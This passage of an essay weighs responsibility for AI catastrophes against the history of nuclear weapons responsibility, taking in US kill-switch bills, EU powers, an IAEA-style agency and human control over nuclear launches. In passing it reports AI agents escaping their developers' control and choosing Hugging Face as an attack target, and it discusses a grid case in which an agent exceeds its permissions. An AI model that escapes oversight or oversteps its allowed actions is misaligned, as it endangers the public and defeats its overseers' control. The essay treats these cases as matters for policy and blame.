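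The White House's main response in 2026 was the voluntary accord that Trump and six company heads signed in September. AP reports that it focused on measures such as internal and external safety audits and left open the possibility of later regulation. Trump has encouraged "self-policing" and objected to anything that might hold back the industry, which he sees as vital to the stock market and to competition with other countries.

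The accord may do some good, but it also weakens two excuses a government might give after a catastrophe, that it saw no danger and that audits were not feasible. If it had asked companies to hire safety auditors, it evidently believed otherwise, and it would have to explain why it let a careless company ignore the request.

### Powers to test and block

Congress could give officials the power to stop a dangerous model. Crowell & Moring describe two House proposals, the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act. Senators were also negotiating a bill that would give developers a duty to design their products to prevent catastrophes (Stan, 2026, *A Senate bill would let Washington block AI models, Reuters reports*). Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, summarised in Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026).

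| Proposal | Who could stop a model | When |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The commerce secretary | Developing, deploying or internally using it "presents an imminent catastrophic risk" |
| Senate negotiators' draft | The government, though the company could go to court | The government judges it unsafe to release |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | It poses a foreseeable, near-term risk of over \$1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control |
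| AI Kill Switch Act | The homeland security secretary | AI systems cause certain catastrophic incidents |

A power that covers only releases would not have affected the unreleased model behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The FRONTIER Act extends to internal use, so it would cover that model. An order under the AI Kill Switch Act would come too late in the grid case, where the engineer had 90 seconds, but it might prevent a second outage. Under Anthropic's draft, the Commerce Department might struggle to persuade a judge that three harmless breaches in 1,000 runs amounted to a near-term risk of mass death.

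These powers are of little use unless officials find out about the three runs. Both the FRONTIER Act and Anthropic's draft would therefore require outside evaluation and incident reports. Evaluators who found an imminent danger covered by Anthropic's draft would have 72 hours to report it.

The European Union already has some of these powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information about general-purpose AI models, test them, and tell a company to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But the EU postponed its rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards weren't ready. If the grid case happened in Europe before those rules apply, the families could ask why the EU had not applied a simpler version until the standards were ready.

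The Congress elected in November isn't to blame for what its predecessor failed to do, but it will start work in January with more warnings than its predecessor had. Crowell & Moring cite an exit poll in which 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. AP found no consensus among lawmakers on which proposals should become law. A member who votes for a good bill has done what she could if Trump vetoes it, but one who obstructs it to protect her own committee's influence has no such excuse.

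### The case for waiting

There are serious arguments against regulating AI early. Officials may not know what to test for, and a rule based on last year's models can make companies spend money on the wrong precautions. Large companies can afford lawyers and testers to comply with regulations more easily than new competitors can. Baker Botts notes that none of the recently disclosed incidents caused widespread deaths or more than \$1 billion in damage, so a legislator might reasonably want better evidence before restricting a useful technology.

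Delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose a testing rule would hold up a medical system for long enough that 40 more people would die. The rule would be worth having only if it cut the chance of an outage that would kill 4,000 people by more than one percentage point. Cutting the chance from 0.5 per cent to 0.1 per cent would save 16 lives on average, fewer than the 40 lost to the delay.

Any power to block a model can be abused. A president could use it to punish a company that had criticised him. This is a good reason to require a judge's approval, as Anthropic's draft does, though Anthropic also has an interest in making the power hard to use.

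These arguments work best against broad or detailed rules. They are much weaker against requiring developers to report when an agent breaks out of a test, or requiring a person to approve actions that could cut off a city's power. Neither measure would delay the medical system in the example. Both resemble the gas-extraction system at the Istanbul tip, which would have cost far less than moving the tip or the people.

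Waiting to tighten the rules until after a small accident, as some might propose, is sensible where small accidents usually come first and do limited damage, but it is a bad plan for a danger whose first serious accident might kill thousands of people. The argument that a foreign rival will go ahead anyway has the same weaknesses as a developer's claim that someone else would have built the system, and it is no reason for a country to leave its own power grid unprotected.

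### The dropped rule, and the people who voted for it

Whether the government in the grid case shares the blame depends on what the testing rule required and why ministers dropped it. If the rule only required developers to run tests, dropping it may have made no difference, because this developer ran tests anyway. If it also required them to show the results to a regulator who could refuse a release, ministers removed the one outsider who might have acted on the three runs.

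Ministers might have had a good reason to drop the rule. Perhaps a review had found that the tests predicted nothing, and ministers were preparing better ones. If they dropped the rule because the industry asked, without finding out what it prevented, they were at least negligent. They would deserve criticism for that even if the rule would not have saved anyone, but it would then be wrong to blame them for the deaths.

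Voters chose this government, so perhaps they share the blame. One vote is unlikely to decide an election, but the stakes may be large. Suppose a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding the election, and the better party would cut the risk of a catastrophe by one percentage point. If the catastrophe would kill 4,000 people, a vote for that party saves 0.000004 lives on average. If it would kill 100 million, the vote saves 0.1 lives, which is a good reason to choose carefully.

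Voters can have a reason to vote carefully without being to blame for the result. They choose between parties with positions on hundreds of subjects, and the voters in the grid case had no way of knowing about the three runs. Someone who voted for a candidate because he promised to scrap safety tests, without caring what the tests were for, deserves some blame. Most of the others deserve little or none, and the dead may have included children and foreigners who had no vote.

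After the Istanbul explosion, Turkish experts assigned a quarter of the liability to the residents, for endangering their families by living beside the rubbish tip. The European Court of Human Rights refused to blame them, because the authorities had let them stay, taxed them and charged them for public services, and could not show that they had told the residents about the danger. By the same reasoning, a government that kept the public ignorant of the dangers of AI could not fairly blame voters for a catastrophe.

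## How does this compare with responsibility for nuclear weapons?

People began arguing about who should be responsible for nuclear weapons before anyone had used one. Most of the candidates resemble those for AI: the scientists who built the weapon, the leaders who can order its use and the states that keep it. The AI system itself is also a candidate, but nobody has seriously proposed holding a bomb responsible.

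### Scientists who warned, left or stayed

In June 1945, seven scientists at the Chicago laboratory of the Manhattan Project, the American programme to build the bomb, wrote a secret report for the government. In *The Franck Report* (1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues argued that scientists could no longer disclaim direct responsibility for how people used their discoveries, as they once could, because nuclear power was too dangerous. They wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or a barren island, in front of representatives of the United Nations, before it considered using one on Japan. They warned that a surprise attack could destroy any chance of controlling nuclear weapons by agreement, and that without an agreement other countries might overcome the American head start in three or four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

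The report had no visible effect. A committee advising the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, had already concluded on 1 June that the United States should use the bomb on Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Franck Report* (2017). The blog Arms Control Wonk (2011) reports that Stimson and his advisers found the scientists' recommendations unpersuasive. One of those advisers was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who ran the laboratory that designed the bomb.

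The scientists still deserve credit for the warning, because they gave it to people who could have acted on it. Heads of AI companies who warn the public of catastrophe deserve less credit, since they are often the ones who decide whether to go ahead.

The physicist Joseph Rotblat went further and left the project. He had joined because he feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Late in 1944 it became clear that the Germans had given up, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. In *Retrospective*, Holdren describes him as the only scientist who left on moral grounds.

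Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined because of Germany. In *Rotblat Account*, he writes that the reason they gave most often for staying was curiosity about whether the calculations would prove correct. Others thought the bomb would save American lives in the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. But he counts all of these among a minority with a social conscience, and says most of the scientists were content to let other people decide how to use their work. In an interview held by the National Security Archive, he recalled that some had thought of waiting for the first test and perhaps leaving after that, though by then the bomb existed.

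Rotblat's departure almost certainly didn't delay the bomb, because the project could replace him. It might have persuaded others to leave, but the intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that he not discuss his reasons. The official story was that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. An AI company that silenced a departing researcher in the same way would prevent most of the good that the resignation could do. It would also be partly to blame if her colleagues made a mistake that knowing her reasons would have helped them avoid.

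Rotblat's case also bears on the argument that if a careful developer doesn't build a dangerous system, a worse one will. He accepted a similar argument when he joined the Manhattan Project, but he kept checking whether it was still true and left when it wasn't. A company that relies on this argument also has a duty to keep checking. If its main rival gives up or falls far behind, the company needs another reason to continue.

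### Known sin

In a 1947 lecture, published the next year as *Physics in the Contemporary World* (Oppenheimer, 1948), Oppenheimer said that "the physicists have known sin", a line people often quote as a confession. But he thought that scientists taking responsibility for the results of their work had achieved very little and would achieve little in future. It mostly amounted to telling learned people to be "properly uncomfortable".

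"The physicists" also covers too many people. It includes Rotblat and physicists who spent the war working on radar. Oppenheimer ran the laboratory and advised on using the bomb, so he bore much more responsibility than most physicists. When a whole profession confesses, nobody has to say who made which decision. The same would be true if an AI executive said after a disaster that "the industry" had failed.

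Percy Bridgman, who had taught Oppenheimer at Harvard, took a very different view in a talk about a year before that lecture. According to Jalloh's *Bridgman and the Normative Independence of Science* (2024), Bridgman thought that making scientists answer for the uses of their discoveries would destroy the freedom science needs. He didn't mind if they took on responsibility voluntarily. In 1948 *Time* quoted him as saying, "If anybody should feel guilty, it's God. He put the facts there."

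Bridgman's argument is a good defence of people who discover something without knowing what others will do with it. The chemists in Berlin who split uranium in 1938, for example, were not planning a weapon. The argument defends Bridgman himself less well, because he worked for the Manhattan Project while it was building the atomic bomb, measuring how uranium and plutonium behave under enormous pressure. Jalloh finds that this kind of work contributed directly to the design of bombs like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

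Douglas (2003) argues in *The moral responsibilities of scientists* that scientists aren't exempt from the moral responsibilities everyone has. One of her examples, which Jalloh discusses, is the worry that the first nuclear test might ignite the atmosphere. Few people would say the physicists should have ignored that possibility for the sake of free inquiry. Koepsell (2009), in *On Genies and Bottles*, also rejects the maxim that only technologists and politicians are to blame, and asks scientists to reconsider their own culpability when their field could have catastrophic effects.

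The same distinction applies to AI. A mathematician who publishes a faster way to train neural networks is more like the chemists in Berlin, at least if she has no particular reason to expect harm. The staff who tested the agent in the grid case are more like Bridgman with his plutonium, because they worked on a particular product and either knew what it was for or could have asked.

### One person who can give the order

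In the United States, the president alone can order a nuclear attack. Neither Congress nor the cabinet has to agree, although an officer could refuse a clearly unlawful order. In China, only the chairman of the Central Military Commission, Xi Jinping, can order a launch, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026).

This makes the first part of the question of blame unusually easy, because a leader who orders an attack with accurate information controls the decision and knows that it will kill enormous numbers of people. The remaining question is whether anything could justify the attack. President Truman seems to have understood his position. By his own account, when Oppenheimer said in 1945 that he had blood on his hands, Truman replied that the blood was on his own hands and that Oppenheimer should let him worry about it.

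Truman was right that he was responsible for using the atomic bomb, but he was probably too generous to Oppenheimer. One person's full responsibility doesn't absolve the people who advised him, and a legislature that leaves such a decision to one person is responsible for doing so.

No court held Truman or any other American to account for Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Survivors sued the Japanese government instead, and in 1963 the Tokyo District Court found that the attacks had violated international law. But it rejected their claims for compensation because international law gave individuals no way to bring them. Japan had also given up its claims against the United States in the 1951 peace treaty.

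### What the nuclear states have promised

In July 1996 the International Court of Justice gave the UN General Assembly a non-binding opinion on whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. The judges split seven to seven, and the president's casting vote decided that such threat or use would "generally be contrary" to the law of armed conflict. But the court could not decide whether it would be lawful in an extreme case of self-defence, when a state's survival was at stake. Any leader who used nuclear weapons would probably claim to be in that situation.

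The judges did agree unanimously, based on Article VI of the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, that states must negotiate in good faith on nuclear disarmament and bring the negotiations to a conclusion. In an essay in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment describes the treaty's disarmament commitment as part of a three-part bargain. States without nuclear weapons agree never to acquire them. In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, with inspections, and the five states that had tested a bomb before 1967 agree to work towards disarmament.

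Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty creates a forward-looking responsibility to pursue disarmament, but it is hard to blame a state for failing to meet it. The article sets no deadline or number of warheads, so a nuclear state can always say that it is still trying. The AI companies that signed a voluntary safety accord at the White House in September 2026 could make a similar excuse. A duty to require human approval before an AI agent can cut off a city's power would be easier to enforce, because anyone could check whether the approval setting was on.

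The 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons deals with victims more directly. Each member state must provide medical care and other support to people under its jurisdiction who have been harmed by the use or testing of nuclear weapons. Members that have used or tested such weapons must help the affected members, but no nuclear-armed state has joined. Kazakhstan, where the Soviet Union tested nuclear weapons, and Kiribati, where Britain and the United States did, have joined and so accepted duties to the victims of other governments' tests.

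Requiring each country to care for its own victims of nuclear weapons has a practical advantage, since sick people shouldn't have to wait for help until the guilty party admits guilt. An AI treaty could likewise require every country to help its own victims immediately. But unless the treaty also bound the countries with leading developers, the governments that had least to do with the harm would bear the cost.

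### The Marshall Islands

Between 1946 and 1958 the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons in the Marshall Islands, a Pacific territory it was then administering for the UN. In an agreement that took effect in 1986, it accepted responsibility for compensating the islanders and paid \$150 million into a fund to settle all claims.

A tribunal set up under the agreement awarded more than \$2 billion, but it could pay only from the fund. It paid well under 1 per cent of its awards for damage to land before the money ran out. American courts dismissed the islanders' further claims, and in 2010 the Supreme Court declined to hear them. The US government has since provided other aid, but it regards the settlement as final.

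A developer that owed \$20 billion to the families in the grid case might be unable to pay. The United States could have paid the islanders in full, but it stopped because the settlement allowed it to. The agreement capped the payments before the tribunal had assessed the damage. A cap on AI developers' liability could also be set far too low if it relies on an early estimate of an unfamiliar kind of harm.

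In 2014 the Marshall Islands brought cases at the International Court of Justice against all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate on disarmament. It didn't ask for money. Only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because only those states had agreed in advance to let the court judge such cases. In October 2016 the court dismissed all three, finding that no legal dispute had existed between the Marshall Islands and those states when it sued, so it never considered whether any of them had broken a promise to negotiate. The judges split eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote decided it.

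### Who chooses the harm?

The historian Harari argues in the interview *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* that people decide which cities to destroy with an atom bomb, but with AI, "the AI starts to make the decisions". He calls AI an agent and every earlier technology a tool.

Margaryan (2025), in *AI is not an agent*, replies to a similar remark that Harari made on television. She says that an agent has to act with forethought and intention, and be able to reflect on its conduct and adjust it, which current machines can't do. In her view, talk of machine agency shifts power to those who design and control the machines, though it seems to shift power to the machines themselves. People who accept such talk may therefore fail to notice who is making the decisions.

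Harari's description fits the events of 2026 better. The agents themselves chose Hugging Face as a target, and their planning came close to what Margaryan means by forethought. But Margaryan is closer to the truth about blame. An agent can choose a target without deserving blame, and people at OpenAI had made the decisions that gave the agents the opportunity to do this.

The word "tool" can also mislead, because when somebody misuses a tool such as a hammer, we blame that person. In the grid case, the users are the staff who typed in a lawful task, and they are among the least to blame. A developer would be happy for the public to think of its agent as a tool, since that would put the blame on users.

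After a deliberate nuclear attack, an inquiry could start with the launch order and the leader's reasons for giving it. After an AI agent causes a catastrophe, there may be no such order, and investigators would have to examine the decisions to release the agent, connect it to other systems and stop requiring a person to approve its actions. The people who made those decisions accepted a risk but did not choose a victim, so they would usually be less to blame than a leader who deliberately destroyed a city, though they might still have been reckless.

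### States or companies

Governments built the bomb and have controlled it ever since, whereas companies build most AI. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024), an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, reports that firms produced 51 notable AI models in 2023 and governments produced two.

Companies worked on the bomb too, but on the government's terms. DuPont, which built the plant that made plutonium for the Nagasaki bomb, took a fee of one dollar on top of its costs, and the government agreed to cover its losses. DuPont's managers could say that the state had chosen the purpose, paid for the work and accepted the risk. In this respect, an AI developer's managers have less of an excuse if their company picks its own products, raises its own money and keeps the profits.

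Victims may also find it easier to sue a company than a state. Americans who had lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada sued their government over their cancers. In 1984, a trial judge found that officials had negligently failed to warn people and awarded damages to some of the plaintiffs. An appeals court overturned the awards in 1987 because federal law blocks most claims against the government over policy choices. Congress apologised in 1990 and created fixed payments for people with certain illnesses, without requiring them to prove fault.

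The families in the grid case wouldn't face this obstacle if they sued the developer. So the shift from states to companies makes it more likely that someone will have to pay for a catastrophe, provided the company has enough money.

Because private firms develop AI, governments can also blame a firm for a catastrophe, an excuse they never had with nuclear weapons. Klyman and Piliero suggest following the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. Like the space liability convention, such a rule would bind only governments that agreed to it, and the history of Article VI suggests that powerful states prefer commitments they don't have to keep strictly.

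### When the harm is a failure

When a nuclear weapon destroys a city, it has worked as designed, and everyone involved in its use knew roughly what would happen. By contrast, participants in the Federation of American Scientists' discussion described the risks of AI as uncertain, changing and more widely spread. A developer can therefore claim not to have known what would happen, while a leader who orders a nuclear strike can't.

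But some nuclear harm was unintended, and those cases are more useful for thinking about AI. On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. The designers expected an explosion equal to about 6 million tons of TNT and got 15 million, because they had misjudged how one form of lithium would behave. Radioactive ash fell on people living on Rongelap, an atoll to the east, and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat.

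American officials had moved the people of Rongelap away before much smaller tests in 1946. In 1954, officials left the islanders at home and didn't evacuate them until about two days after the explosion. Nobody meant to poison them, and officials may have had an excuse for not predicting an explosion equivalent to 15 million tons of TNT, but they knew that fallout was dangerous and that people lived nearby. The developer in the grid case is in much the same position, because it had already seen its agent exceed its permissions.

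The two technologies differ more in the benefits their makers can claim. A power station can run on nuclear fuel that is useless for a bomb, so inspectors can permit power stations and forbid bombs. Klyman and Piliero point out that no such line divides safe AI from harmful AI, since a system that helps chemists find new drugs might also help a terrorist make a nerve agent. Developers therefore can't clear themselves by claiming to make only peaceful AI, though a system's potential for harm isn't enough to condemn them either.

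### Tracing the harm to its source

Satellites and radar can usually show where a missile came from, and a nuclear explosion leaves particles that other countries can collect. But analysts still have to interpret this evidence. After the 1949 Soviet test, American aircraft picked up radioactive material, but Panda writes that analysts disagreed about whether it came from a weapon. Truman apparently doubted for years that the Soviet Union had the bomb.

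Evidence of who is responsible is often weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. After the July attack, Hugging Face couldn't tell which model was responsible. If a developer has published a model's weights, investigators might identify the model and still not know who was running it.

When the cause of a harm is hard to trace, whoever caused it is still responsible, but the victims can be left without anyone to sue. Developers and deployers decide what their systems record, so they should answer for missing records as well as for the harm. If the power company had kept no log of what its agent did, it couldn't fairly ask the families to prove which action had cut the power. A state that hid where its missiles were launched from in a nuclear crisis would be reckless, because a rival might retaliate against the wrong country. An AI developer that lets its agents act under false identities creates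 a milder version of the same danger.

### An atomic agency for AI?

If AI is as dangerous as nuclear weapons, it seems natural to control it in the same way. Sam Altman and the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, have both proposed an international body for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear technology and inspects civil nuclear sites to check that states without nuclear weapons aren't secretly making them.

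In *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the think tank Chatham House, Afina and Lewis (2023) object that the agency depends on the physics of nuclear weapons. These weapons require particular materials, such as plutonium or highly enriched uranium, and inspectors can detect tiny traces of them. AI is mostly software, and people use it for a wide range of purposes.

Klyman and Piliero accept that AI has one physical bottleneck, because training an advanced model takes a great many specialised chips. In 2024 the United States and China controlled more than two-thirds of the world's computing power. But once a developer releases a model openly, others can copy it without limit and cheaply remove its safeguards. An agency could therefore monitor the training of large models much better than their use.

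Even the training would be hard to police. Panda explains that the IAEA can define in advance how much nuclear material is significant, such as 8 kilograms of plutonium. Nobody can give an equivalent figure for computing power, because the danger also depends on the data, the training methods and the system's design. A limit of 10²⁶ operations, as in the Future of Life Institute's model bill, would miss a smaller model trained more cleverly.

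Politics may be a bigger problem than physics. The Non-Proliferation Treaty worked partly because most states accepted that a few others would have weapons they lacked. AI Frontiers notes that China has deterred the United States with about 600 warheads, 16 per cent of the American total of 3,700. Leaders tend to see AI as a winner-take-all race, so they would be much less willing to settle for 16 per cent of a rival's capability. The IAEA also concentrates its inspections on states without nuclear weapons. An AI agency that copied this would inspect nearly every country, but not the two whose companies build the most capable systems.

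One of the objections from 2023 is weaker now. Afina and Lewis wrote that there was no hard scientific evidence of "an existential and catastrophic risk" from AI. The break-ins of 2026 show that agents can escape their developers' control, which is the main element of the grid case, though they don't show that AI could destroy humanity. Afina and Lewis also thought that relying on AI in critical infrastructure could create serious weaknesses, but none that would be catastrophic for the species. An outage that kills 4,000 people would not threaten the species, but it would still be a catastrophe.

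Specialists still doubted in 2026 that the nuclear model would work. More than 60 met in Washington that February for a Federation of American Scientists discussion and favoured smaller steps, such as agreed limits on the most dangerous uses, shared testing methods and regular talks between experts. The scientific panel on AI that the UN created in 2025 resembles the alternative Afina and Lewis recommended, a body like the one that assesses climate change research. The panel can report the evidence to governments, but it can't inspect companies or demand their test results.

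The objections rule out copying the IAEA, but not a more modest arrangement. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on rules for their warships, including advance notice of dangerous manoeuvres. Klyman and Piliero suggest that countries could similarly notify one another of dangerous AI incidents or the start of large training runs. This wouldn't require anyone to count software. It would also make blame easier to assign, because a government that had received a notice about escaping agents couldn't later say it didn't know they could escape.

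They also mention the electronic locks that stop anyone from setting off a nuclear weapon without a code. The United States shared this technology with the Soviet Union because an accident on either side would have endangered both. AI developers should likewise share methods for keeping agents within their limits. If a developer kept a reliable method secret to protect its profits, it would be partly to blame for a rival's accident that the method would have prevented.

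### Keeping people in charge of the launch

The two subjects overlap because armed forces might use AI to help decide whether to launch a nuclear weapon. The best-known case of a person overruling a machine in this setting predates modern AI. On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when satellites signalled that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. He told his superiors it was a false alarm, because he thought a real attack would involve far more than five missiles and he didn't fully trust the new system. The satellites had apparently registered sunlight on high clouds as missile launches.

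Petrov couldn't have launched anything himself, and the commanders above him might have had doubts of their own. But he had things the engineer in the grid case may have lacked: independent reasons to doubt the machine, a few minutes to think, and the authority to report an alarm as false. His superiors later reprimanded him for not keeping his log properly. If he had believed the satellites and a war had followed, he would have been a convenient person to blame, but the people who put an unreliable system into service would have been more at fault.

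Governments have since made several statements in favour of human control. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, though their statement isn't a treaty. Section 1638 of the US defence act for 2025 makes it American policy that AI should not undermine the principle that carrying out a president's nuclear order requires positive human action, but it sets no penalty for breaking that policy. In 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a non-binding resolution on the dangers of integrating AI into nuclear command systems, calling for human control over them. Most nuclear-armed states did not vote for it.

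These statements still matter for blame. A leader whose government had publicly insisted that people must decide could hardly say afterwards that the AI did it. If he had handed the decision to a machine, he would be to blame for that too.

AI Frontiers cites a King's College London study in which language models resorted to nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of simulated crises, but argues that leaders are very unlikely to let a model make that decision in reality. An enemy could feed it false data, and nobody has data from a nuclear war to train it on. Above all, politicians don't hand over their most important decisions, and dictators are even less likely to. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the Chinese military found none for AI to make nuclear decisions.

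This is persuasive about peacetime, but fear can give leaders a reason to delegate. In the early 1980s Soviet planners worried that an American strike might kill the leadership before it could respond. They reportedly considered a fully automatic system for retaliation, then rejected it and built one called Perimeter that left the last step to officers in a bunker. Their choice supports AI Frontiers' conclusion, but it is harder to believe that no government would ever choose full automation when the Soviets had considered it.

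AI Frontiers is more worried that AI will make people more likely to start a nuclear war. AI-generated deception could mislead a leader about what an enemy is doing, and commanders may put too much trust in systems they don't understand. New missiles that use AI to manoeuvre around defences could also cut the time to decide from 15–30 minutes to less than ten. People under such pressure tend to seize on the first idea they hear. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials proposed some of their most dangerous options in the first days, and had time to discard them.

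A promise to keep a person in charge of the launch covers only the last step. The participants in Washington said that AI is already part of some nuclear command systems. They saw little danger in using it for maintenance, but thought that using it to combine early-warning data could increase the risk of an error. They also valued slow human conversations between rivals, because these give a crisis time to calm down.

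Suppose an AI system wrongly reports an attack, and a president with six minutes to decide orders a nuclear response. She formally controls the decision, but she is acting on false information that she has no time to check. That would reduce her blame, though by less than it would reduce the grid engineer's, because a president can change the system before a crisis and the engineer probably couldn't. The officials who relied on an untested warning system would share the blame, as would earlier leaders who let the decision time shrink to six minutes while promising that a human would always decide.
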